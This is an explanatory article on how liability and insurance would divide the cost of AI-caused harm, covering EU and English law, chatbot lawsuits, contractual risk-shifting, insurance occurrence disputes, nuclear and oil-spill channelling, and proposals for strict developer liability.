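The incidents of 2026 reopened the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, said that several members of the European Parliament now see gaps in the law, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss. He said they worry that the law doesn't fully protect the public or European businesses when large AI companies run experiments that harm others.

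Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. Since August 2, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But the Act gives victims no right to compensation. Even if Virkkunen is right that regulators have adequate powers to prevent incidents, a business might still have trouble recovering its losses afterwards, as the members of parliament say.

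### England and Wales

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has published a draft statement on how existing private law in England and Wales applies to AI harms. It was open for consultation until February 2026 and doesn't bind the courts. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* summarises its main conclusions.

The taskforce starts from the principle that an AI system can't be liable. The people and companies that develop, deploy or operate it are generally liable only if they were negligent. Employers can also be liable for their employees' careless use of AI. The exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability, meaning liability without negligence, for physical harm from defective products. It's unclear how the Act applies to software. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law, is reviewing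 the Act.

Claims for purely economic loss are harder to win because they generally require a special relationship, usually involving a contract, in which one party voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. A business that lost sales because a stranger's AI agent disrupted its supplier would probably recover nothing.

Meghan Higgins, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks causation will be especially hard to assess when several firms developed and trained an opaque system. Her colleague David McIlwaine expects courts may develop new evidentiary presumptions. But if a court does find several parties liable for the same indivisible damage, English law usually lets the victim recover everything from any one of them. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 then allows a court to divide the damages among them in whatever way it finds just and equitable.

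### The chatbot lawsuits

Lawsuits over chatbots are beginning to test how far responsibility extends beyond the company that runs the service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company that runs Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on earlier chatbot technology.

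In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google. Hilbert explains that Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks, even though it had no direct part in deploying the chatbot. The ruling suggests that a case can proceed against a company that supplied only a component, at least if the company knew about the danger. But the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was at fault or what its share of the responsibility would have been.

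In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the developer and the deployer are the same company, and the dispute is over whether the user and other people contributed to the harm. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself following months of conversations with ChatGPT. In its response, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that his misuse of the service had caused or contributed to it. It also pointed to his failure to heed warnings and to other people's failure to respond to signs of his distress.

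Even if OpenAI loses, its argument about other people's fault could reduce what it pays. California uses several liability for losses such as the loss of a child's companionship, so any fault the jury assigned to someone outside the lawsuit would reduce that part of the award. The driver's fault reduced Tesla's compensatory damages in *Benavides* in much the same way.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. A claim that a company misled the public mainly concerns the company's own statements, so a court may not need to divide blame between the company and a violent user. A court deciding compensation for the victim of a particular attack would also have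 to consider the attacker's part.

Hilbert proposes a general method for dividing responsibility. It separates an AI system's life into stages: choosing what the system should optimise for, training it, deploying it, using it, and watching for harm afterwards. The share borne by the parties at each stage would depend on how specifically they intended the kind of output that did the damage, and how foreseeable it was. If their contributions can't be separated, they would be jointly and severally liable.

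This checklist is useful but less precise than it looks. Hilbert explains the idea by comparing an AI developer to the maker of a six-sided die, who chooses the range of outcomes but not the result of any roll. If a rare run of rolls were dangerous, a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person rolling the die. That seems fair when only that person can get hurt, but it is much less persuasive when the victims are strangers who never saw the warning, as in the $9 billion case.

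Hilbert accepts that the method leaves a gap when one company supplies the data, a second trains the model, a third trains it further and a fourth deploys it. Proving each company's share would be difficult, and courts have few precedents to follow. The chatbot cases have not filled this gap, because they either ended early or concern one company that had two of the roles.

### How contracts move the loss

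A court can decide who is liable to the victim, but a contract may determine who finally pays. The UK taskforce notes that whether a party can pass losses along the chain typically depends on "warranties, indemnities, limitations and exclusions". A warranty is a promise about the product, and an indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Limitations cap what one party owes the other, and exclusions rule out certain claims.

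Suppose the developer in the $9 billion case had capped its liability to the deployer at $20 million, and the deployer had promised to indemnify the developer for any claim arising from a missing check. The contract wouldn't limit what the victims could collect, because they never signed it, but it would affect how the two companies divided the loss. If the victims collected $4 billion from the deployer, the deployer could recover only $20 million from the developer because of the cap, even if its own fair share was $1.5 billion. If they collected all $9 billion from the developer, the developer could try to pass the whole bill to the deployer, subject to the state's rules on indemnities.

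An indemnity can cover only as much as the company that gave it can pay. If the deployer had $500 million, the developer would still be at least $8.5 billion short. Contracts with small customers therefore can't protect a developer well against catastrophic losses, though they could shift nearly all of a loss of a few million dollars to the customer.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. This is a fair concern, since a small firm that needs a leading model may have no power to negotiate. But the institute's campaign document gives no evidence of how common or one-sided such terms are. Developers also sometimes take on their customers' risks. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to cover certain business customers against copyright claims over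 their AI tools' output.

Contracts that shift liability can be useful. If only the deployer can turn on a check, a contract that makes it pay for leaving the check off gives it a good reason to turn the check on. McIlwaine regards contracts as the most straightforward way for businesses to address the risks of AI. But companies write these contracts to suit themselves, and a developer that expects someone else to pay may be less careful.

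The AI LEAD Act would make unenforceable any term in a developer's contract with a deployer that waives rights or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm from the system. This would probably rule out a low cap on liability, and it might protect a deployer's right to recover money from a developer after being held liable in its place. It's less clear that the wording covers indemnities, because a developer with an indemnity remains fully liable to the victims and gets its money back from someone else. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill would explicitly void business contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto others. The EU directive prevents companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but mostly lets them decide among themselves who bears the cost.

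### Applying the rules to the $9 billion case

The EU directive has the clearest rules for several liable companies, but it would not cover the loss in the $9 billion case because all the victims were businesses. The proposed American laws do not clearly separate deployers from users. The AI Agent Accountability Act distinguishes developers from operators, and either the deployer or the user might count as the operator. The AI LEAD Act classes both as deployers, and would excuse both if they had only been careless and the developer could pay.

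| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state negligence law | In force | Liable if carelessness left the flaw in place | Probably liable, unless the court applies the but-for test strictly | Same as the deployer |
| Colorado's AI law | Enacted | **Does not reach the case**, which involves no discrimination | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Liable if careless or if the flaw was a defect, but **businesses may be unable to sue** | Liable if it misused the model intentionally, or if the developer can't pay or is out of reach | Same as the deployer |
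| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill | Liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known the agent could hack | Liable if it counts as an operator and knew of the danger | Same as the deployer |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Liable even if careful | Existing law would presumably apply | Existing law would presumably apply |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026 | **Does not reach the case**, because only businesses lost property | Not reached | Not reached |
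| Negligence law in England and Wales | In force | Liable if carelessness left the flaw in place | Probably liable for the whole loss, with a claim for contribution | Same as the deployer |

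## Why are losses with many contributors hard to insure?

Few companies could pay billions of dollars in damages themselves, so how much victims collect often depends on insurance. An insurer uses fairly small premiums from many policyholders to cover the large losses of a few. Murray (2009), in *The Law of Describing Accidents*, explains that this relies on the law of large numbers. The more policyholders an insurer has, the more predictable their total losses become, provided that one policyholder's loss doesn't make another's more likely.

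An insurer has to define a loss, estimate its likely cost, determine which policy covers it, and spread it among policyholders who won't all suffer losses at once. Each of these tasks is harder when several parties contribute to the loss.

### One occurrence or two?

Most business liability policies pay up to a limit for each "occurrence", however many people claim. The policyholder usually pays the first part of the loss from each occurrence, called the deductible. The standard American policy defines an occurrence as an accident, but this definition is little help in counting occurrences.

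Murray gives the example of an importer of animal medicines that keeps its warehouse lights off to save electricity. It sends the wrong drug to each of 12 dealers, who each supply 10 farmers, and animals die. A court that looks for the underlying cause would find one occurrence, the decision to keep the lights off. A court that looks for the acts that made the importer liable would find 12, one for each shipment. A few courts count injuries instead and would find 120.

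In the $9 billion case, suppose the code ruined $10 million of equipment at each of 900 businesses, and a court made the deployer liable for all of it. The deployer's policy pays up to $100 million per occurrence after a $1 million deductible, with no overall cap:

| What counts as an occurrence | Number | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent getting stuck | 1 | $100 million |
| Each route the code took | 2 | $200 million |
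| Each business's loss | 900 | $8.1 billion |

A higher count doesn't always help the policyholder. If the code had instead cost 90,000 businesses $100,000 each, counting by business would leave every loss below the deductible, and the insurer would pay nothing. Insurers can limit this uncertainty by capping the total they pay under a policy, as many now do, but the cap leaves more of a catastrophe uninsured.

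The best-known dispute of this kind followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when two hijacked planes destroyed the World Trade Center towers. Silverstein Properties had leased the complex that July and arranged about $3.5 billion of property insurance per occurrence from about two dozen insurers. It could collect up to that amount if the two crashes counted as one occurrence, and up to $7 billion if they counted as two.

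Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so courts had to work out what each had agreed to. According to the 2003 appeal ruling in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (OpenJurist), a form circulated by Silverstein's broker treated all losses from "one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence. A form from the insurer Travelers didn't define "occurrence".

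In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence for insurers that had used the broker's form, while another jury found two occurrences for nine insurers that had relied on the Travelers form. Insurance Journal reported that the finding of two occurrences could double the nine insurers' bill to $2.2 billion. An appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006 and found no error in the different results, because the insurers had agreed to different terms (Claims Journal (2006)).

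Silverstein could collect at most $4.68 billion. Insurers had paid only about half of that when the last seven settled for $2 billion in May 2007. By then the two sides had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on litigation (Claims Journal, 2007).

This happened even though nobody disputed what had destroyed the towers, and all the policies covered the same buildings. After an AI catastrophe, the developer, the deployer and the user would each have their own insurers, and the same night could count as one occurrence under one policy and 900 under another.

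Murray proposes counting losses as separate occurrences only if they are statistically independent. This fits the way insurers calculate premiums, and all losses from one flaw in one model would probably count as a single occurrence. Insurers could then predict their largest payment much better, but the 900 businesses would have to share one $100 million limit.

### Estimating a risk that depends on strangers

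Insurers have little data on AI losses. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that most of their answers rested on opinion rather than data. The costs also vary enormously, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over a chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both figures come from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

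More data would help, but an insurer also has to predict what people other than its policyholder will do. The deployer's insurer can ask whether the deployer has turned on the required check, but it can't easily find out how often the developer's model gets stuck or which users have added a second connection. If the developer released an update that made the flaw ten times as common, the expected loss from one deployment would rise from the $12,000 given earlier to $120,000, even though the deployer had changed nothing.

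The insurer also needs to know how much money the other contributors have. Suppose a smaller accident costs $60 million, the deployer's share is one-sixth, and its policy has a $50 million limit. Under several liability, the insurer owes $10 million. Under joint and several liability, if no one else can pay, the deployer is liable for the whole $60 million and the insurer owes the full $50 million limit.

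Losses involving the most advanced models are hard to insure partly because insurers lack access to the models. Anthropic, for example, limits who can use its Mythos model because of its cyberattack capabilities. A June 2026 analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, concluded that such restrictions leave insurers unable to evaluate these models. A deployer's insurer has even less access to the relevant information than the developer's insurer.

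### Which policy pays?

If the 900 businesses have property insurance, their own insurers pay first. Those insurers can then normally take over the businesses' right to sue (subrogation) and use it against the developer, the deployer and the user, whose liability insurers run the defence. If the developer's insurer pays more than the developer's share, it can try to recover the difference from the deployer's insurer. Many of the lawsuits after a large accident are therefore, in effect, between insurance companies.

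Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that private insurance lets AI firms compensate victims without first working out who in the supply chain was at fault. This applies best to insurance that victims hold themselves. A liability insurer generally doesn't have to pay compensation until its policyholder is liable or agrees to settle, so it has a reason to dispute fault first.

Contracts can leave an insurer with little to recover. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to whatever the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An insurer that takes over a customer's claim is normally bound by the same limit. If the customer paid OpenAI $2 million that year and lost $40 million, the customer's insurer could recover at most $2 million from OpenAI. The limit wouldn't apply to those without a contract with OpenAI, such as the 900 businesses.

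One company may also have several policies that could apply. A computer failure can lead to lost income, lawsuits from other people and a government investigation, and Reed Smith's *Recovering from the CrowdStrike Outage* explains that these may fall under cyber, general liability and directors' insurance respectively. Insurers of the same company can even disagree about how many occurrences there were. In a case that Murray describes, Michigan Chemical shipped a toxic flame retardant in place of an animal feed supplement, and farmers' claims came to $45 million. Several of its insurers argued that there was one occurrence, which would have limited the cover to $28 million, while another insurer and the company argued that there were more. The court counted each wrong shipment as a separate occurrence, which doubled the cover to $56 million.

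The identity of another contributor can also determine whether an insurer pays. Merck, a drug company, suffered heavy losses in the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments blamed on Russia. Its insurers refused to pay because its property policies excluded acts of war. Merck won the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024. Many cyber insurers now explicitly exclude state-sponsored attacks. If a government's hackers used a careless company's AI agent, the company could be liable for the damage but uninsured because the hackers worked for a government.

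It is also unclear whether policies written before AI agents existed cover losses that agents cause. Some cyber policies cover the acts of a "user". If that word means an employee or contractor, the policies may not cover what an agent does by itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated in a July report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention the risk and whose premiums don't reflect it.

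### The CrowdStrike outage

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. It can expect about 100 losses a year, totaling $1 billion. If the losses are independent, the total will almost always be between $700 million and $1.3 billion. But if all the companies rely on one AI model and can only fail together, each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $100 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs access to $100 billion, and each new customer that relies on the model adds $10 million to that amount.

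Ordinary software has already caused a moderate version of this problem. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix, an insurance services firm, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024).

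Other estimates were similar, although they didn't all cover the same companies. The broker Guy Carpenter expected insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, while the analytics firm CyberCube expected $400 million to $1.5 billion (Gorelick, 2024, *CrowdStrike outage will cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in damages*). CyberCube thought this might be the largest loss in the history of cyber insurance, but even its high estimate was about 10% of the industry's $15 billion in annual premiums.

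Insurers lost little in the CrowdStrike outage, partly because their policies limited what they had to pay. Many large companies had low coverage limits and had agreed to bear the first part of any loss. Most cyber policies also start paying only after about eight hours of disruption, as Digital Watch's *Cyber insurers emerge as winners amid recent CrowdStrike IT outage* explains, and some don't cover failures that aren't caused by attacks. The outage is weak evidence that insurers can absorb correlated losses, because their customers bore most of the cost.

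Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at around $500 million. In October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike, alleging that the company had sent out the update without even minimal testing or trying it on a few machines first. CrowdStrike filed its own lawsuit, blaming Delta's negligence for the scale of the cancellations. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both said Delta had outdated systems and had refused offers of help (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*).

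The update started the outage, and Delta's systems may have prolonged it. A court could compare Delta with airlines that recovered sooner and treat the extra days as a separate part of the loss, which makes this loss easier to divide than the one in the $9 billion case. The update would still be a but-for cause of the extra days, because Delta would have had no outage without it.

In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue much of its case against CrowdStrike, including its claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike's lawyer said that even if Delta won, Georgia law would probably limit the damages to a few million dollars, according to 2LT. Meanwhile, passengers were suing Delta over refunds.

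CSIS argues that AI is worse than cyber risk in this respect, because a break-in at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, while a flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of its users at once. The CrowdStrike outage shows that this contrast is overstated, since ordinary software can also fail at many companies at once. AI losses may also be less correlated than they look, because companies use the same model for different tasks and with different safeguards. A flaw that ruins equipment at one company may do nothing at another. In the $9 billion case, for example, the code would have stayed contained if the deployer and the user had followed the rules. An insurer could reduce its exposure by requiring safeguards that don't depend on the same model.

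### Exclusions and specialist cover

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. CSIS reports that over 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests by April. In July, Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

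Insurers don't always use the exclusions they get approved. AIG got permission to use one but said it had no current plans to do so. The wording also varies. W. R. Berkley's version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. A company whose policy has that exclusion could lose its cover because a supplier had used AI somewhere in a product, or because a plaintiff alleged this. The more organisations contribute to an accident, the more likely at least one of them was using AI.

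Cover for injuries and physical damage caused by defective AI was still available under ordinary liability policies in October 2025. That month, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, published a table comparing 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. It marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded, but this overstates the gap in cover because a company needs only one suitable policy for each risk. Companies don't expect employment insurance to cover a data breach, for example.

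Specialist insurers offer policies written for AI, but the amounts are small compared with a catastrophe:

| Cover | Reported limit | Share of a $9 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, for one customer | $25 million | 0.3% |
| AIUC, for one customer | $50 million | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's own cover for emerging AI risks | About $300 million | 3.3% |

Cover also depends on the type of customer. An addition to AXA XL's cyber policies covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Insurers can more easily inspect a company that controls its model, so the businesses that depend most on others being careful may find it hardest to buy cover.

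OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a business sets up and owns to cover its own risks. A captive can set money aside and buy insurance from other insurers. By itself, it doesn't spread the risk, because its owner still bears the loss.

The market for AI insurance may improve. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American law professors, argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable would turn out to be exaggerated or unfounded, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and specialist cover would probably grow, as it did for cyberattacks. This is plausible for frequent, modest losses such as those from chatbot errors, but less convincing for correlated catastrophes, since cyber insurers still limit their cover for those after more than two decades. CSIS is more pessimistic and wants governments to license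 independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing idea, sponsored the CSIS study.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Whether insurance reduces accidents depends on which of two effects is larger. Supporters hope that inspections and risk-based premiums will prevent accidents. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for.

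Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect little benefit from AI insurance, based on what happened with cyber insurance. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to learn which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. To assess security, they relied on long questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

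Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers will not tie premiums closely to how safely developers act. Claims data will be scarce and quickly out of date. Proper inspections are expensive and need expertise that most insurers lack, and an insurer that pays for them may lose business to a cheaper rival. A developer whose premium stays the same whatever it does has no financial reason to spend more on safety. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want governments to require testing, audits and incident reports directly.

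Cyber insurance has had at least some success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, such as requiring a code sent to a phone as well as a password, standard practice. But checking whether a company uses multi-factor authentication is much easier than checking whether an advanced model will behave safely in unfamiliar situations.

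Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that insurers often fail to reduce harm and tries to identify when they succeed. He thinks they have the most potential to do so for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, since these people can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Developers may also neglect these risks because they are racing for market share, their founders are overconfident, or they couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway.

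Trout doesn't expect the existing market to realise this potential. He proposes a law that would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks and forbid them from relying only on captives. It would encourage them to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit from wider demand for AI insurance, though he says the company didn't fund the article.

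The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes from a competitive market with thousands of varied customers, and it is a good reason to expect ordinary AI policies to do little for safety. A single insurer with a handful of customers could inspect each one closely without losing business to cheaper rivals. If the developers owned the insurer, they might also let it examine models that outside insurers can't. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others, since they would all lose money if one caused a disaster. It is still doubtful that the insurer's inspectors could tell a dangerous model from a safe one, because no insurer has experience of AI catastrophes.

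A mutual that small would also spread losses poorly. If five developers shared a $9 billion loss equally, each would pay $1.8 billion, and a flaw in a technique they all used could cause losses for every member at once. Adding hundreds of deployers would bring in more money but make close inspection impractical.

An insurer that covered only developers would have little influence over deployers and users, so it would have to make developers monitor their customers and cut off those who broke the rules. It would still have to predict how a court would divide the blame. Trout finds that insurers would reduce harm most if the law made developers liable without proof of fault, or made them the only parties liable.

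## Should one party pay for an AI catastrophe whatever the others did?

According to *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* (2010), almost every nuclear liability law channels claims to one named party, no matter who else contributed to the accident. People who want a similar rule for AI mostly argue from that example.

### How nuclear channelling works

Suppose a badly made valve fails at a French reactor, and radiation makes people nearby ill. Under the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty that covers much of Western Europe, the victims sue the plant's operator. They have to prove that they suffered damage and that it came from a nuclear accident at the plant or from the plant's nuclear material, but not that anyone was careless.

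The victims can't sue the valve maker, even if it knew the valve was faulty. The operator generally can't recover the money from the valve maker either, unless their contract allows it or someone caused the damage on purpose. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008) explain in *Compensating Nuclear Damage* that the operator is liable even for a terrorist attack, but has a defence if the cause was war or insurrection.

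The treaty requires the operator to carry insurance and lets governments limit what it owes. The original limit was only about $25 million at 2008 exchange rates. Changes agreed in 2004, which took effect in 2022, raised the operator's minimum liability to €700 million. A companion treaty adds €500 million from the country where the plant is and €300 million from the member countries together, for a total of €1.5 billion. Beyond that, victims depend on national law. Germany, for example, has made its operators liable without limit, so channelling doesn't require a cap.

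Supporters of channelling say it keeps lawsuits simple and makes better use of insurance. If victims could sue everyone who designed, built or supplied part of a reactor, each of those companies would want its own policy against the same accident, and insurers would have to hold money in reserve for every policy.

### The American system

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American victim can sue the valve maker, but the operator's insurance also covers the valve maker and anyone else who is liable. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability* calls this economic channelling, in contrast to the legal channelling of the treaties. The valve maker pays nothing under either system, but in the United States a court can still find that it was at fault, and it might lose customers as a result.

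After a severe release of radiation, operators have to waive most of their defences, so victims don't need to prove carelessness. After a smaller one, the ordinary law of the state applies. The money comes in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
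| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

The first layer is fairly cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million a year.

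If a reactor accident did $9 billion of damage, the site's insurer would pay $500 million and reactor owners would together owe the other $8.5 billion, or about $89 million per reactor. Most of those owners would have had nothing to do with the accident. The law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so full payment could take about four years.

No American accident has used up the first layer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The total cost, including litigation, was about $71 million. These payments are good evidence that the system can handle modest claims, but the industry has never had to collect the second layer.

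Price-Anderson also prevents many of the disputes between insurers that would follow the $9 billion AI loss. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so nobody has to work out which of a dozen policies applies. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents companies that benefit from the Act, says the Act also brings claims together in one federal court.

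### Paying first and claiming later

Oil spill law makes one party pay the victims but lets it seek repayment from the others afterwards. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the "responsible party" is normally the owner or operator of the ship or facility the oil came from. It must pay for cleanup and other damages, including lost profits, even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose a stranger's speedboat hits a tanker, and the tanker's owner says the stranger caused the spill. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, the owner must still pay claimants first, and can then try to recover the money from the stranger or a federal fund. To escape liability, the owner must prove that the stranger was the sole cause, that it took due care, and that it took precautions against the foreseeable acts of such strangers. It can't use this defence to blame its employees or most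 of its contractors, and it loses the defence if it fails to report the spill.

Making one party pay whatever the others did separates who pays the victims from who was at fault. For example, BP was a responsible party for the Deepwater Horizon spill, but a court could still find Transocean and Halliburton partly at fault.

India tried something similar for nuclear power. Its 2010 law made the operator pay victims but let it recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services caused the accident. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, this exposed suppliers to open-ended liability and was a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter India.

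India replaced the law in December 2025. An operator can now claim from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone meant to cause nuclear damage. The new law also doubles the cap on operators' liability for the largest plants to 30 billion rupees (about $340 million), according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). The government covers losses above an operator's cap, up to an overall limit of roughly $400 million.

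CSIS's *Back in Play* points out that American companies can now compete to sell reactors and fuel in India. Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, objects that the old rule gave suppliers a critical incentive to make their equipment safe. That may be true, but the rule can't have done much for the safety of foreign reactors, because nobody was willing to sell them. India's experience is better evidence that claims against suppliers can reduce supply than that they prevent accidents.

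### Two proposals for AI

Nuclear law makes the company running the plant pay and protects the company that designed the reactor. Both of the main AI proposals reverse this rule, making the developer, which designs the system, pay instead of the deployer, which runs it. The reversal makes some sense when a developer runs its model on its own servers and rents out access, because it can watch how people use the model and cut them off. It makes less sense when the developer has published the model's weights, because it can then do neither.

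Trout's 2024 proposal covers "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout leaves the exact definition open, but it could depend on the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or whether the event affected critical infrastructure. Only the developer of the frontier model (one of the most capable available) would be liable, even if it was not at fault. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongly caused the harm or failed to limit it.

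Trout would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance. One argument for compulsory insurance is that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. Trout thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Government schemes would deal with losses too large to insure.

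The Future of Life Institute published its model bill for US states in July 2026. Under Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, frontier developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

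The deaths or injuries could count as a catastrophe whether they came from a single event or from small harms that added up over 12 months across all of one developer's models.

The bill covers companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that develop or control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), applies the threshold to the model instead. If a company had trained one model above the threshold and another below it later caused a disaster, the company would be liable under the bill's wording but not the summary's. The bill's version is harder to evade because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power.

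If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, the victims could collect full damages from any one of them. The developer that paid could then claim from the others in proportion to their "causal contribution". The bill lists three factors for a court to consider, and carelessness isn't one of them. A developer that tested thoroughly could therefore owe as much as one that didn't test at all.

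The bill exempts deployers, users, cloud providers, universities and several other groups, but only from liability under the bill itself. Victims could still sue a careless deployer for negligence. The institute's companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would authorise joint and several liability across the AI value chain. The exemption therefore protects these groups much less than the nuclear treaties protect a valve maker.

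| | Trout (2024) | Model bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable without fault | The developer | Every frontier developer in the chain, jointly and severally |
| Can victims sue deployers and users? | No | Yes, under other laws |
| What counts as a catastrophe | Criteria left open, and could include near misses | Fixed thresholds for deaths, injuries, infrastructure and property damage |
| Cap on liability | Yes | No |
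| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No |
| Claims between developers | Not discussed | According to causal contribution |
| Published weights | Not discussed | Liability for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release |

### Who would pay for the $9 billion loss?

The model bill would cover the $9 billion case if the developer had passed the computing threshold, because the property damage was well over $1 billion. Trout's proposal would presumably cover it too. Under either, the developer would be liable even if no reasonable test could have found the flaw.

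How much the victims collected would depend on how much money was available. Suppose the developer can raise $3 billion, the deployer has $500 million, and the user has nothing:

| Rule | Developer or its insurer pays | Deployer pays | Victims get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, with a $20 billion cap and full insurance | $9 billion | Nothing | $9 billion |
| Trout, with a $5 billion cap and full insurance | $5 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |
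| Model bill, with no insurance | $3 billion | Up to $500 million | Up to $3.5 billion |

In this example, insurance helps the victims much more than the right to sue the deployer does. But the first row depends on insurers selling a $20 billion policy, and OpenAI has reportedly found only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

Making one party pay can also restore the incentive that shared liability weakens. In the earlier example with 5,000 deployments, a developer that expected to pay the whole $60 million instead of two-thirds of it would spend the $50 million needed to remove the flaw.

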